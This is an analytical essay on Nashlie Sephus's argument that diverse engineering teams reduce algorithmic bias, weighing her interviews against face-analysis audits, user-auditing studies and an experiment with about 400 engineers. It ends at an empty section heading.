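# Nashlie Sephus's argument that workforce diversity reduces algorithmic bias

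## Who Nashlie Sephus is and what she argues

Nashlie Sephus is an American computer engineer who tests Amazon's artificial intelligence (AI) services for bias. She also founded The Bean Path, a technology nonprofit in Jackson, Mississippi. Since at least 2019 she has argued that technology companies should make their teams more diverse, and one of her reasons is that engineers can release a product that works well for themselves and badly for people unlike them. Many people who work on AI ethics hold some version of this view, but Sephus's job has been to measure the errors at Amazon, whose own face-analysis software raised concerns about racial bias.

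Sephus earned her doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech in 2014. In 2019 she told CodeNewbie, a podcast for people learning to program, that her thesis dealt with the cocktail party problem, which is how to separate one voice or instrument from a recording in which several overlap. Much the same mathematics works on images, and while still a student she wrote the first prototype for Partpic, an Atlanta startup whose app identified screws, bolts and washers from a photograph. She later became the company's chief technology officer.

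Sephus learned a lot at Partpic about training data, the examples a machine-learning model learns from. There were few usable pictures of hardware online, so the team took its own from many angles and in different light, trying to anticipate what customers would photograph. A carriage bolt looks much like a hex bolt from some angles, and the model needed enough detail to tell them apart.

Amazon bought Partpic in 2016 and hired Sephus and ten of her coworkers, according to a profile in The Institute (2021), a publication of the engineering society IEEE. She first managed software development for Amazon's visual product search. In 2019 she moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, to audit tools such as Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image and face analysis service, for bias. An audit is a systematic test for unequal errors, and either a system's maker or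 outsiders can carry it out. Sephus told the computing podcast ACM ByteCast (2024) that she moved after *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had drawn attention to disparities in commercial face-analysis services. In June 2020 Amazon barred police forces from using Rekognition's face recognition for one year, and in May 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

By October 2024 she was describing herself as a principal AI scientist on a team that evaluates AWS's models for speech, text, images and video as well as faces. She no longer managed people. A Women of Color profile from about the same time calls her a principal in AI and machine learning at AWS. An undated biography, PIN Georgia's *Nashlie Sephus*, calls her a Principal AI/ML Evangelist, a job that involves more public speaking. The ByteCast interview is also her latest traceable statement on diverse teams.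 It is more than two years old, so her title or views may have changed.

### What algorithmic bias means

Algorithmic bias is a system's tendency to make more errors, or more harmful ones, for some groups of people than for others. A system can have a serious bias and still look accurate. Suppose an auditor tests a face-analysis service on 1,000 photographs and finds 30 errors, an error rate of 3%. If 100 of the photographs show darker-skinned women and 20 of the errors are on those photographs, the error rate for these women is 20%, compared with about 1% for the other 900 people. The 20% is a subgroup error rate, the share of wrong results for people who have several traits in common (here skin tone and sex). The overall rate obscures this difference because these women make up only a tenth of the test. If the auditor had included just ten of them, the same service would have had an overall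 error rate of about 1.3%.

Breaking the results down by one trait at a time may not help either. In *Responsible AI in Practice*, the slides for a keynote she gave to a United Nations technology programme, Sephus (2022) gives an example with 32 people. Of the single people, 7 get a good outcome and 9 a bad one. The figures for the married people are the same, so comparing the two groups shows no difference. She then splits both groups into employed and unemployed. Two of the four subgroups each have 7 good outcomes and 3 bad ones. In each of the other two, all six people get the bad outcome.

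Sephus told ACM ByteCast that equal error rates for every group are very hard to achieve, and that a biased product is often acceptable if its maker is open about what it can and cannot do. She objects to "unwanted bias", not to every difference in error rates. Her goal in reducing bias is therefore something short of perfect equality, and a fair test of her argument should use the same standard.

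In her slides, Sephus also briefly explains where the bias comes from. Society has biases, training data reflects them, and models tend to amplify them. Her explanation does not mention the makeup of the engineering team, but engineers do decide which data to use and which groups to test. Her remarks about diversity are relevant here because team composition (who designs, builds and tests a system, by background and experience) could affect those decisions.

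### What she has said about diverse teams, 2019 to 2024

Sephus made the argument earliest and most clearly in the 2019 CodeNewbie interview. The host asked about a *New York Times* article on face recognition in Detroit and its higher rate of false matches for Black people. Sephus answered with her own example, a video-call camera that worked better for her lighter-skinned colleagues than for her. She said engineers need "a very diverse group" in the design of a product and unbiased data to test it on, "so that things like that don't happen". She added, "That's why it's important to increase diversity of your tech teams." In the same answer, she asked for input from people of many different backgrounds and for extensive testing before release.

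She did not rank these measures or say how much she expected each to help. A company that followed her advice and got a fairer product could not tell from the result whether the new colleagues or the longer testing had reduced the bias.

Sephus likes coding bootcamps and self-teaching, but she also said in that interview that big companies look for conventional degrees when they hire, so underrepresented groups who lack advanced degrees often have no part in product design. She praised the mix of people at Partpic, which included men and women of different ages, both technical and non-technical. Together they had to find an object of known size that customers could photograph beside a screw, so that the app could work out the screw's dimensions. They considered credit cards, which raised privacy problems, and dollar bills, which crumple and tear, and settled on the penny. This example is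 weak evidence about algorithmic bias, because skin tone and accent don't affect the measurement of a screw.

(The Institute, incidentally, described Partpic as an all-Black female startup, which does not fit Sephus's own description of the team. Perhaps the magazine had the company's leadership in mind.)

In 2020 Sephus spoke more about her own work than about hiring. In an April interview with Amazon's science site, quoted by Women of Color, she called herself "a black woman with a southern accent" with a personal interest in making the technology accurate, and said, "I'm dedicated to identifying potential blind spots." The remark ties her background to the faults she looks for, but she did not say that Amazon should hire more people like her. Later that year she introduced SageMaker Clarify, an Amazon tool that helps developers find bias in their data and models. GeekWire reported that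 she told the audience bias can enter at every stage of machine-learning work. Computing's *AWS' new tool is designed to mitigate AI bias*, another account of the launch, explained bias as unequal accuracy across groups such as age, gender or income bracket. Her point about stages could support an argument for diverse teams, since people make choices at each stage, but at the launch she was presenting software as the help available.

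In 2021 she told The Institute that the Partpic group was "probably the most diverse engineering team Amazon had ever had" when it arrived. She was evidently proud of this, but did not claim that the team's diversity made its products fairer.

Sephus gave a TEDxJackson talk, "The Why and How of Diversity in Tech", no later than February 2022, when the notes to Modern Figures Podcast's *Cultivating Tech* (2022) listed it. According to a short summary in The Enterprisers Project's *7 TED Talks to help IT leaders address DEI challenges* (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion), she argued that a thriving economy needs equitable opportunity, then discussed why technology lacks diversity and what people can do about it. The title suggests that the talk is the fullest version of her argument, but the summary doesn't mention biased products, though it is too short to rule out that she discussed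 them. The economic argument is separate from the one about bias, because someone could accept it and still think that the makeup of a team has no effect on error rates.

Sephus gave the keynote with the 32-person example later that year, and AI for Good's recording of it, *Responsible AI in practice*, went online on 8 November 2022. Her slides recommend "Get the right people in the room" as a practice, straight after identifying the goals of the product. A list of seven lessons learned includes "Representation matters", which, from the slide alone, could refer to the people on a team or to the people in a dataset. Five of the other six lessons are about testing and measurement.

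*Can responsible AI guidelines keep up with the technology?*, a report on the keynote in ITU News, from the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes her more plainly as saying that "a more diverse generation of leaders in machine learning is crucial." She added that the industry should train more diverse populations and that large companies have a responsibility to contribute. She was using her employer's wording, or something very close to it, since one of the slides lists educating "a more diverse generation of leaders in ML" among Amazon's commitments on responsible AI. She may well believe it, given what she had said in 2019, but the line is weaker evidence of her personal view than her unscripted answer to CodeNewbie. The report also presents greater diversity as a way to include communities that AI has left behind, and doesn't mention error rates.

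The argument is hardest to attribute to Sephus in the 2024 interview. She described a car's voice-dialling system that misheard her accent, and asked of the people who design such systems, "who do they have in mind?" The lesson about teams came from the host, Rashmi Mohan, who said that having Sephus there had quickly helped the company see that the product was not built for everybody, and that this showed the need for people with different perspectives. Sephus replied, "Yeah, absolutely," and the conversation moved on to governance.

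The show notes for ACM ByteCast's *Episode 59* give a different impression: "Diversity in AI development teams is crucial, Nashlie notes." They attribute to Sephus a point that the host, Mohan, made, and they strengthen it. Mohan had talked about identifying a problem, whereas in the notes diverse voices ensure that technology is designed for all users. Sephus agreed to the milder version, so quoting the notes as her view credits her with a guarantee she did not give.

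### Three readings of the claim

The claim that diverse teams reduce algorithmic bias can mean different things, and Sephus's remarks support some of them more than others.

People who argue that workforce diversity reduces algorithmic bias may mean that diverse teams notice more failures. That is true only if people with different faces, voices and histories run into different faults, and somebody hears about those faults before customers do. Sephus does claim that diverse teams notice more failures, though usually through examples from her own life and seldom as a general rule. This is also the most natural reading of her exchange with Mohan.

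They may instead mean that diverse teams build fairer models. This requires more than somebody noticing a fault. Somebody with the time and authority must then change the data, the model or the release date, and the error rate for the affected subgroup must fall. Sephus makes a qualified version of this claim. In 2019 she said that such failures would not happen with both a diverse design group and unbiased test data, which makes team composition one of several factors. She has not estimated how much it contributes or cited any comparison between products from more and less diverse teams.

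She also says fairly little about how a more diverse workforce would lead to less biased algorithms. She comes closest when discussing annotators, the people who label the examples used to train or test a model. In 2019 she told CodeNewbie that bias can come from whoever does the labelling, since even "short hair" and "long hair" are relative, and she recommended writing careful guidelines. In 2024 she suggested to ACM ByteCast that companies might consider diversity among annotators, or else train them properly and check that they agree. She therefore treats training as a possible substitute for diversity.

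Nothing Sephus said between 2019 and 2024 shows her claiming that diverse hiring is enough to fix algorithmic bias. That is the strongest reading of her argument, and critics of diversity programmes in technology often attack it. She gives advice on data and testing alongside her advice on hiring, and in the 2022 keynote, as ITU News reported, she said that enforcement should not be left to technologists governing themselves. This would apply to a diverse group of technologists too, so her own account implies that hiring could not be enough.

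## How a builder's own experience can reveal a failure

For a diverse team to notice more failures, three things have to happen in order. The product fails for someone on the team. She works out that the failure has a pattern, perhaps connected with her voice or skin. Then her colleagues take her seriously enough to test for it. Sephus's two personal stories each cover part of this sequence. The Rekognition case covers all of it, although the people who first saw the problem did not work for Amazon.

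### A voice in a car and a face on a call

Around 2007 or 2008, between her first degree and graduate school, Sephus had a long internship at Delphi, which designed Bluetooth radios for the Toyota Camry and other cars. Drivers dialled by speaking a number aloud. She told ACM ByteCast that the system always got certain numbers wrong when she said them. Her colleagues in the Midwest regularly tested it with her voice because she had a Southern accent. She couldn't dial her own number or her mother's, which made the product "pretty much useless" to her.

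A fault like this can look minor in average figures. Suppose the system always misheard one of the ten digits when spoken in her accent and understood the other nine perfectly. Its accuracy per digit would be 90%, but it would fail on about 65% of random ten-digit phone numbers, because only about 35% of them (0.9 to the tenth power) avoid the digit it mishears. An engineer who looked only at accuracy per digit might well have released it.

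Sephus does not say that anyone fixed the system. Her story shows that a colleague's voice can expose a fault, and it stops there.

In one respect, recruited testers would have done better than a single builder. With one speaker, engineers can't easily tell whether the problem is the accent or something peculiar to her voice, but with thirty or forty Southern speakers they can. Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, an essay by academics who work with AWS, describes how the company now gathers speech from large groups of representative speakers with different accents, has every word carefully transcribed, and compares the share of wrong words across accents. It also warns against using professional actors, whose trained diction isn't typical of how people talk.

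But a company can recruit speakers with different accents only after somebody has realized that accents might matter. The academics admit that nobody can anticipate everything. They give the example of a hospital floor where the hum of a new imaging machine, at a particular frequency, causes the transcription service to make more errors, possibly more for some accents than for others. A colleague who uses the product every day may notice a problem that nobody had anticipated. Delphi's engineers may have thought of accents only because Sephus had one. If they had already thought of them, a few dozen paid speakers would probably have been more useful to them than one intern.

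Recruited testers could not as easily replace Sephus's own experience with video calls. She told CodeNewbie that when she sat in front of a sunny window, the camera usually turned her face into a silhouette, while it worked fairly well for her lighter-skinned colleagues. She often shows screenshots of this in her talks. The cause may be the camera's exposure rather than a model trained on unrepresentative data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) points out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and that a badly exposed picture loses information, which more varied training data would not restore.

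A tester needs both dark skin and a bright window to see this fault. A company could recruit plenty of darker-skinned testers, sit them in an evenly lit room and miss it. A darker-skinned person who takes calls in an ordinary office will come across it sooner or later. Customers will too, once the product is on sale. Sephus did not name the software or say whether she had reported the problem to its maker.

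### From a white mask to an audit of Amazon

The research that led Amazon to move Sephus to its face team also began with a failure the researcher experienced herself. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Congress in her *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) that face-analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. That experience prompted her to start testing companies' software, as O'Brien reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* for the Associated Press. She knew roughly where to look from her own experience, but her audits measured a different fault, in how software labels a face male or female after detecting it.

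She and Timnit Gebru first needed suitable photographs. They checked two existing test collections and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. So they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have a high share of women, and the countries lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist settled each person's place on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers counted types one to three as lighter and four to six as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company also known as Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru reported these error rates:

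| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. There, Microsoft's classifier made errors only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them.

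Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be the cause, since it could correlate with facial geometry or "gender display norms" that were less common in the companies' training data. Hairstyle is an obvious example of such a norm.

Sephus told ACM ByteCast that *Gender Shades* included Amazon among the services with disparities, but Amazon was not in that study. It was in the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), for which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini used the same portraits in August 2018 to retest the original three companies and to test Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos. The original three had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's Rekognition made no errors on lighter-skinned men but mistook 19% of women and 31% of darker-skinned women for men, according to a summary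 in Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems*.

Rekognition was therefore nearly as inaccurate for these women in August 2018 as IBM's service had been in the spring of 2017. By August 2018, the first audit had been public for about six months, and any company selling face analysis could have read it and run the same test. Lack of personal experience may explain why the industry missed the problem at first, but it is a much weaker excuse for Amazon after the audit was published.

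### Amazon's response

Frontline's August 2019 interview *Anima Anandkumar* gives a critical insider's account of how Amazon reacted. Anandkumar was a principal scientist at AWS until 2018 and later signed a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. She said Amazon's official answer was that parts of the study concerned facial analysis (guessing traits such as gender), which is a separate application from face recognition (working out whose face it is).

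Labelling gender and identifying a person are different tasks, so a 31% error rate in the first does not mean that Rekognition would identify the wrong person 31% of the time. Anandkumar objected that the two are related. She argued that labelling gender is easier, so a system that does it badly for Black women may well do badly at recognising them too. She called the response "not completely accurate" and said she had wanted one from Amazon's scientists, with performance figures.

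Her argument is a good reason to test face recognition, but it can't replace the test. Her claim that software has to get a person's gender right before it can get the identity right is too strong, because a recognition system can compare two faces without labelling either as male or female. Still, Amazon could have published error rates by group for both gender classification and face recognition, and by her account it answered with a point about categories.

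### The hair-length finding

In 2019, a few months into her job on the face team, Sephus told CodeNewbie that the new project, "Fairness and Faces," involved public relations and public policy as well as machine learning. Part of the technical work was to find out why a model might label a woman as a man, the error Raji and Buolamwini had measured.

Five years later she told ACM ByteCast that the team had found the cause was hair length, "something that we didn't even expect". She said the team reduced the disparities and then applied the same method to Amazon's other AI products. She gave no error rates from before or after the change, so her account doesn't show how much of the gap hair length explained.

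A published experiment makes her explanation more believable. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to separate skin tone from everything that tends to accompany it. All four list AWS as an affiliation, and one, Pietro Perona, is a colleague whose talk on bias Sephus recommended to CodeNewbie's listeners in 2019. The paper doesn't list her as an author or thank her, so calling it her team's work would be a guess.

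Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty they wanted to overcome. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 30% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone, and that 80% of the darker-skinned women in a test have short hair but only 10% of the lighter-skinned women do. The error rate will be 24.4% for darker-skinned women and 4.8% for lighter-skinned women, so skin tone will seem to cause the difference. The parliamentary portraits had a similar imbalance, since almost none of the lighter-skinned women in them had short hair.

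Balakrishnan and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. Within each set, the faces were meant to differ only in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender. Because the generator did not always produce what the researchers had asked for, paid annotators rated every picture, and the researchers threw out faces that looked fake or ambiguous. They ran the remaining 5,335 adult faces through two gender classifiers they had trained themselves.

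On a copy of the parliamentary test, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the artificial faces, skin tone made no consistent difference, but the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair. A statistical analysis of all the traits together found significant effects for facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age, and a negligible effect for skin tone.

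An engineer choosing a remedy based on the parliamentary test might add more pictures of dark-skinned women to the training data. The experiment might lead the engineer to add pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race instead.

The result has limits. The researchers did not test Rekognition or any other commercial service. Their generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and nobody had rated the pictures for earrings. A classifier could have used the earrings as a clue, making it seem more accurate on dark-skinned women than it was. The experiment also covered only gender labelling. For face recognition, Buolamwini cited a government-backed study of 11 commercial systems in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor.

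The bias remains even if hair length explains the errors. If darker-skinned women wear their hair short more often, a classifier that is less accurate for women with short hair will still mislabel them more often, and they will bear the consequences.

### What the case does for Sephus's argument

The case supports Sephus on an important point, that a builder's own experience can reveal a failure. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on the existing gender tests, and only 4.4% of the people in one of the older photograph collections were darker-skinned women. It seems unlikely to be a coincidence that the researcher who set out to measure the gap was a Black woman for whom such software had failed, and that the other two lead researchers, Gebru and Raji, are also Black women.

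However, they did it from outside Amazon. (Gebru was less clearly an outsider to the companies she audited, since the paper lists her affiliation as Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of them.) Sephus was already at Amazon, but she worked on visual search until the disparities had become public. A company can employ someone likely to spot a failure and get no benefit if she works on a different product. Sephus's argument therefore depends on diversity in the team that builds and tests a system, and company-wide workforce figures would be weak evidence of that.

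The hair-length finding also shows a limit of personal experience. Buolamwini's experience pointed to skin tone and led her to a real disparity, but it did not identify the cause. Sephus is a Black woman too, and by her own account the answer surprised her team. It did not surprise everyone, since *Gender Shades* remarks on gender display norms, and Balakrishnan and colleagues credit an earlier study with noticing that hair length, gender and skin colour were correlated. But in both cases the idea came from analysing test results.

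### Studies of who detects failures

Two anecdotes and one audit can't establish that people's backgrounds generally affect which failures they find. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied the question more systematically in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*. They recruited 23 ordinary users with varied backgrounds and watched each one search Google Images for harmful results while thinking aloud. The participants then kept a two-week diary of similar problems online, and some later met in groups to discuss them. The diaries contained 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching.

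Eleven participants referred to their own identity when they explained what they looked for or how they judged it. One, who was plus-size, noticed the lack of larger bodies in pictures of a "group of people". Participants also disagreed about similar results. After searching for a beautiful woman, one thought every race was represented, while many others complained about the lack of racial variety.

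This is decent support for Sephus, but the same study suggests that people can gain some of this knowledge second-hand. Eleven participants drew on their relationships and conversations, and twelve on news, films or other media (the groups overlap). One objected to the pictures of Black men that came up for "thug" and mentioned having a Black partner. Another thought of maids as a search topic because of the film *The Help*. An engineer who listens to her friends and reads widely might catch some failures that would never affect her.

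DeVos and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of auditors is crucial, and suggest matching people to tasks by their relevant experience. Their study was too small to show how much more a diverse group finds, and they did not compare it with a homogeneous one. Some participants predicted a bias, found little or no evidence of it, and still decided they had been right. A team that relied on its members' impressions would make the same mistake, so the testing step is necessary.

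In *End-User Audits*, 17 people without technical backgrounds examined a popular model that detects toxic comments. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received less attention. The model missed veiled forms of hate, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Someone who had only heard such a word as an insult could easily have thought the model was right to flag it.

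More recently, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, a tool that lets users compare the outputs of generative AI systems, see what other users have found and file structured reports for people who can address the problems. In a three-week trial, the tool helped users notice possible harms, and interviews with industry practitioners suggested that the reports were clear enough to act on.

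All three studies relied on users rather than a company's engineers. They make it more plausible that background affects what people notice, and also suggest that a company could get much of the benefit without changing whom it hires. Amazon Science describes one way to do that, the "bias bounty", in which a developer invites outsiders to look for biases in its models.

Users lack information that engineers have. Ten of the 23 people in the study by DeVos and colleagues had trouble telling whether a bias was really there. One group, discussing YouTube recommendations that seemed to favour men, couldn't tell whether the algorithm or the viewer's own search history was responsible. An employee with access to the data and an unreleased version could find out before any customer ran into the fault.

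## Whether a more diverse team produces a fairer model

Even if a diverse team notices more faults, its composition makes the model fairer only if it changes a decision about the data, labels, tests or release. Sephus has given advice on all of these, but much of it would help any team, so her argument about diversity needs more evidence than the quality of that advice.

### Sephus's advice on data, tests and release

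Sephus told ACM ByteCast that bias can enter at every stage of the work, so one person who ignores good practice at an early stage can spoil all the later work. If she is right, a diverse group of designers can't make up for careless data cleaning.

Sephus told ACM ByteCast that training a model on the same number of examples from every group does not always make it fair. She gave an example from a workshop, where participants had a model that read handwritten digits but kept confusing 1 and 7. They added a few more examples of only those two digits. She implied that this solved the problem, and said that accuracy on the other digits did not fall.

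The likely reason is that some digits are harder to recognize than others. A 1 and a 7 differ mainly in the stroke at the top, and some people put a small flag on their 1s. A 0 looks like few other digits, so a model may learn it from far fewer examples. With the same amount of data for each digit, the model would then make more errors on some digits than on others. Sephus calls the remedy equity in data, as opposed to equality, because some groups need more resources than others to reach the same result.

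Digits are an easier case than people, though. Every picture in a digit dataset is labeled with the correct digit, so anyone can count the errors for each digit and see which ones the model gets wrong most often. A photograph of a face is not labeled with the person's hair length, which Sephus's team had not expected to matter. Someone has to think of a trait before the team can collect more examples of it, and people from different backgrounds might think of different traits.

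Sephus recommends comparing error rates across subgroups, such as women in the United States who are not native English speakers, or people in one zip code with a certain income. But five traits with three values each make 243 subgroups, so a test of 1,000 people would have about four in each. Even 20 people are too few for much confidence, since two errors among them could reflect a true error rate of anywhere from about 1% to 32%. In her 2022 slides, Sephus says that measurements of bias need error bars, and that teams short of time, money, staff and data should decide which tests come first. That decision takes judgement, so team composition might matter here too.

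The slides also warn that engineers expect a new version of ordinary software to do at least as well as the old one on every input, but expect a new machine-learning model to do so only overall. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 3% for 900 people and raises it from 5% to 12% for another 100. The overall rate falls from 5% to 3.9%, and a team that looks only at that figure will release the update.

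Sephus would not necessarily hold back a biased model, since she accepts some bias if the company discloses it. AWS publishes service cards that describe the kind of data it tested a model on, how best to use the model and which uses it did not intend. This is reasonable for a business that can read the card and choose another product. It does much less for the person whose face or voice the business puts through the service, who will probably never see the card. A card can also disclose only the bias that somebody has measured.

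Partpic's penny solved a design problem, not a fairness problem, and even so it did not suit everyone. When the CodeNewbie host asked about customers abroad, Sephus said that the team was training its model on American coins and was open to adding European ones. The group's mix of ages, sexes and technical backgrounds did not lead it to a reference object that people everywhere carry. (It may simply have wanted to start with American customers.)

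### Who labels the data

The measures Sephus suggests for annotators (diversity, training and agreement checks) suit different problems. She told ACM ByteCast that in 2019 she and her colleagues looked at ready-made datasets on the market and found labels that were missing or "just flat out wrong". Training and agreement checks should catch many such mistakes, whoever the annotators are.

Offensive language is harder to label because even careful annotators can disagree. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) review ideas from philosophy and social science that apply to machine learning in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*. They cite research on labelling hate speech in which the gap in performance between African American English and other English varied between annotators. They consider it plausible that annotators' identities explain part of the variation, but the research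 they cite does not establish that.

They also cite an online experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants' gender was a significant factor in their predictions, and its effect depended on the defendant's demographics. The participants were making decisions rather than labelling training data, but both tasks involve reading about a case and recording a judgement, so the result makes it more believable that a labeller's background affects the labels.

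A diverse group of annotators can still produce biased labels if each label is decided by majority vote. Suppose five annotators vote on each comment, and a fifth of the people in the pool know that a community uses a certain slur for itself in a friendly way. If the company picks annotators at random, those who know will be in the majority for only about 6% of the comments that use the slur this way. Doubling their share of the pool to 40% raises the figure to about 32%, so the company would still mislabel about two-thirds of these comments.

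Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest matching annotators to material in their own dialect, for example in Spanish, where offensive terms vary widely between countries. They add that likely targets of hate speech may be better at recognising it, but acknowledge that reading it all day may also harm these annotators more. In either case, the benefit comes from giving the comment to someone who understands it. A diverse pool makes that possible, but the company still has to assign the work sensibly and avoid treating every disagreement as a mistake.

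### An experiment with about 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on whether an engineer's background affects a model's fairness. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied the program to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The scores came from an international OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check the predictions against actual scores.

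Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. The researchers had hoped for more experienced people, and the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered in advance, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, called for 200 hired developers.

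The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Representative | None |
| Biased | None |
| Biased | A reminder that the data might be biased |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for biased samples |

A realistic selection problem biased the data against women. In every condition, the researchers scored the programs on a representative group of people. They also varied the rewards for accuracy and tested for discrimination by changing only a candidate's gender and comparing the predictions.

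Cowgill and colleagues found that the training data caused most of the bias. A third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

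In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a summary of a talk by Cowgill, Klein (2020) reports that both biased data and biased programmers affected the results. Klein's explanation is that data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. This explanation does not support Sephus's argument, because it concerns how hard the engineers worked rather than their race or gender.

The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased programs. In this study, the test measured how readily people link gender with careers. The result for women counts against a simple version of the argument, in which a woman writes a fairer program because she is a woman. The data was biased against women, so the experiment had a good chance of showing this effect if it existed.

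The evidence on race is much weaker. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which leaves about five in each condition. With so few people, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Women made up 29% of the engineers, so the finding on gender deserves more weight.

The researchers did find one advantage to demographic diversity. Engineers from the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make errors on the same predictions. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave a more accurate result than averaging two men's, because the woman's predictions were just as accurate but had errors in different cases.

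The technology news site VentureBeat apparently first reported the study under a headline calling white men the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected the headline and text for misinterpreting the findings. The corrected article still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", but the researchers' claim was about prediction errors.

### Why averaging does more for accuracy than for bias

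Let s² be the variance of one engineer's prediction errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Let r be the correlation between any two engineers' errors, where 1 means that they always err together and 0 means that one engineer's errors tell you nothing about the other's. The average of n engineers' predictions then has an error variance of

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

To get this, add the n individual variances to the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divide by n².

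In a hypothetical example with two engineers and s² = 1, the variance of the average is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9 if the correlation r is 0.8, and 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7 if r is 0.4. Hiring more people does not make up for their similarity, because the variance can never fall below rs². At a correlation of 0.8, the variance for a hundred engineers would still be about 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 for two engineers at a correlation of 0.4.

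Averaging the programs' predictions cancels their biases only when those biases run in opposite directions. If every program predicts women's scores 10 points too low, the average will also be 10 points too low. If one is 10 points too low and another is 2 points too low, the average is 6 points too low, and the company would do better to use the second program alone. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women's programs were less biased than men's, so their result gives reason to expect a mixed pair to be more accurate, but not less biased.

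Greater accuracy can still narrow a gap between groups. Suppose the error variance is 4 for women, because the training data covers them poorly, and 1 for men. Averaging the predictions of two programs whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 reduces the variances to 2.8 and 0.7. The gap shrinks from 3 to 2.1, although the variance for women is still four times that for men.

The engineers worked alone, and the researchers averaged the results afterwards. A company could do the same by asking several people to build models separately and combining the results. A team that agrees on one design at the start might lose the benefit of averaging, since it would have only one set of errors.

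### How working together could help

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that the experiment left out most of the ways diversity could improve a team's work. People with different lives may know different things, and together they can cover more of a complicated problem. This helps little when a task is easy or follows prescribed steps.

Diversity can also change how people talk, even if they all know the same things. Members of a homogeneous group tend to assume that their colleagues already know what they know, so they leave things out. They also hesitate to disagree, and they accept one another's claims too readily. People in mixed groups expect differences, so they are more likely to share what they know and check what they hear.

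The engineers worked alone, so they could not benefit from better discussion. They also had little use for special knowledge, because the researchers had already chosen what to predict, how to measure success and which variables to use, and had disguised the variables' names. For example, a woman who knew the stereotypes about girls and mathematics might have had trouble telling which column recorded gender.

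This is a good objection to using the experiment as proof that diversity does nothing, but it isn't evidence that diversity works. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also concede that many engineers work on problems that somebody else has defined. For those jobs the experiment is a reasonable guide, and it suggests that a company won't get less biased models simply by hiring different people to carry out the same fixed assignments.

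Team composition could matter more when people decide what a model should predict. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mention a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. Black patients had less access to care and less money spent on them, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Even perfect cost predictions would have left that bias in place. Someone who had seen relatives go without treatment might have questioned the use of cost, but so might a health economist of any background.

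A company that wants this benefit has to know what kind of diversity it needs. A team with 60% of its members from the dominant group and none from a historically excluded group can score the same on a measure of simple balance as a team with those shares reversed. The two teams would probably notice different problems. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also think that belonging to a group makes insight into how institutions treat it more likely but not automatic, because people gain that insight by engaging with the issues.

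Research on teams in general offers only modest support. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that reviews pooling many studies find effects of sociocultural diversity on performance ranging from positive to slightly negative. Results tend to be better where colleagues are open to difference, power is fairly equal and leaders support people from marginalised groups. Diverse groups can also reach better answers while feeling less comfortable, and they may take longer to agree. A manager with a release date might count the delay as a failure even if the model turned out fairer. Whether employees have the power to insist on the extra time is a separate problem.

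### Evidence from working teams

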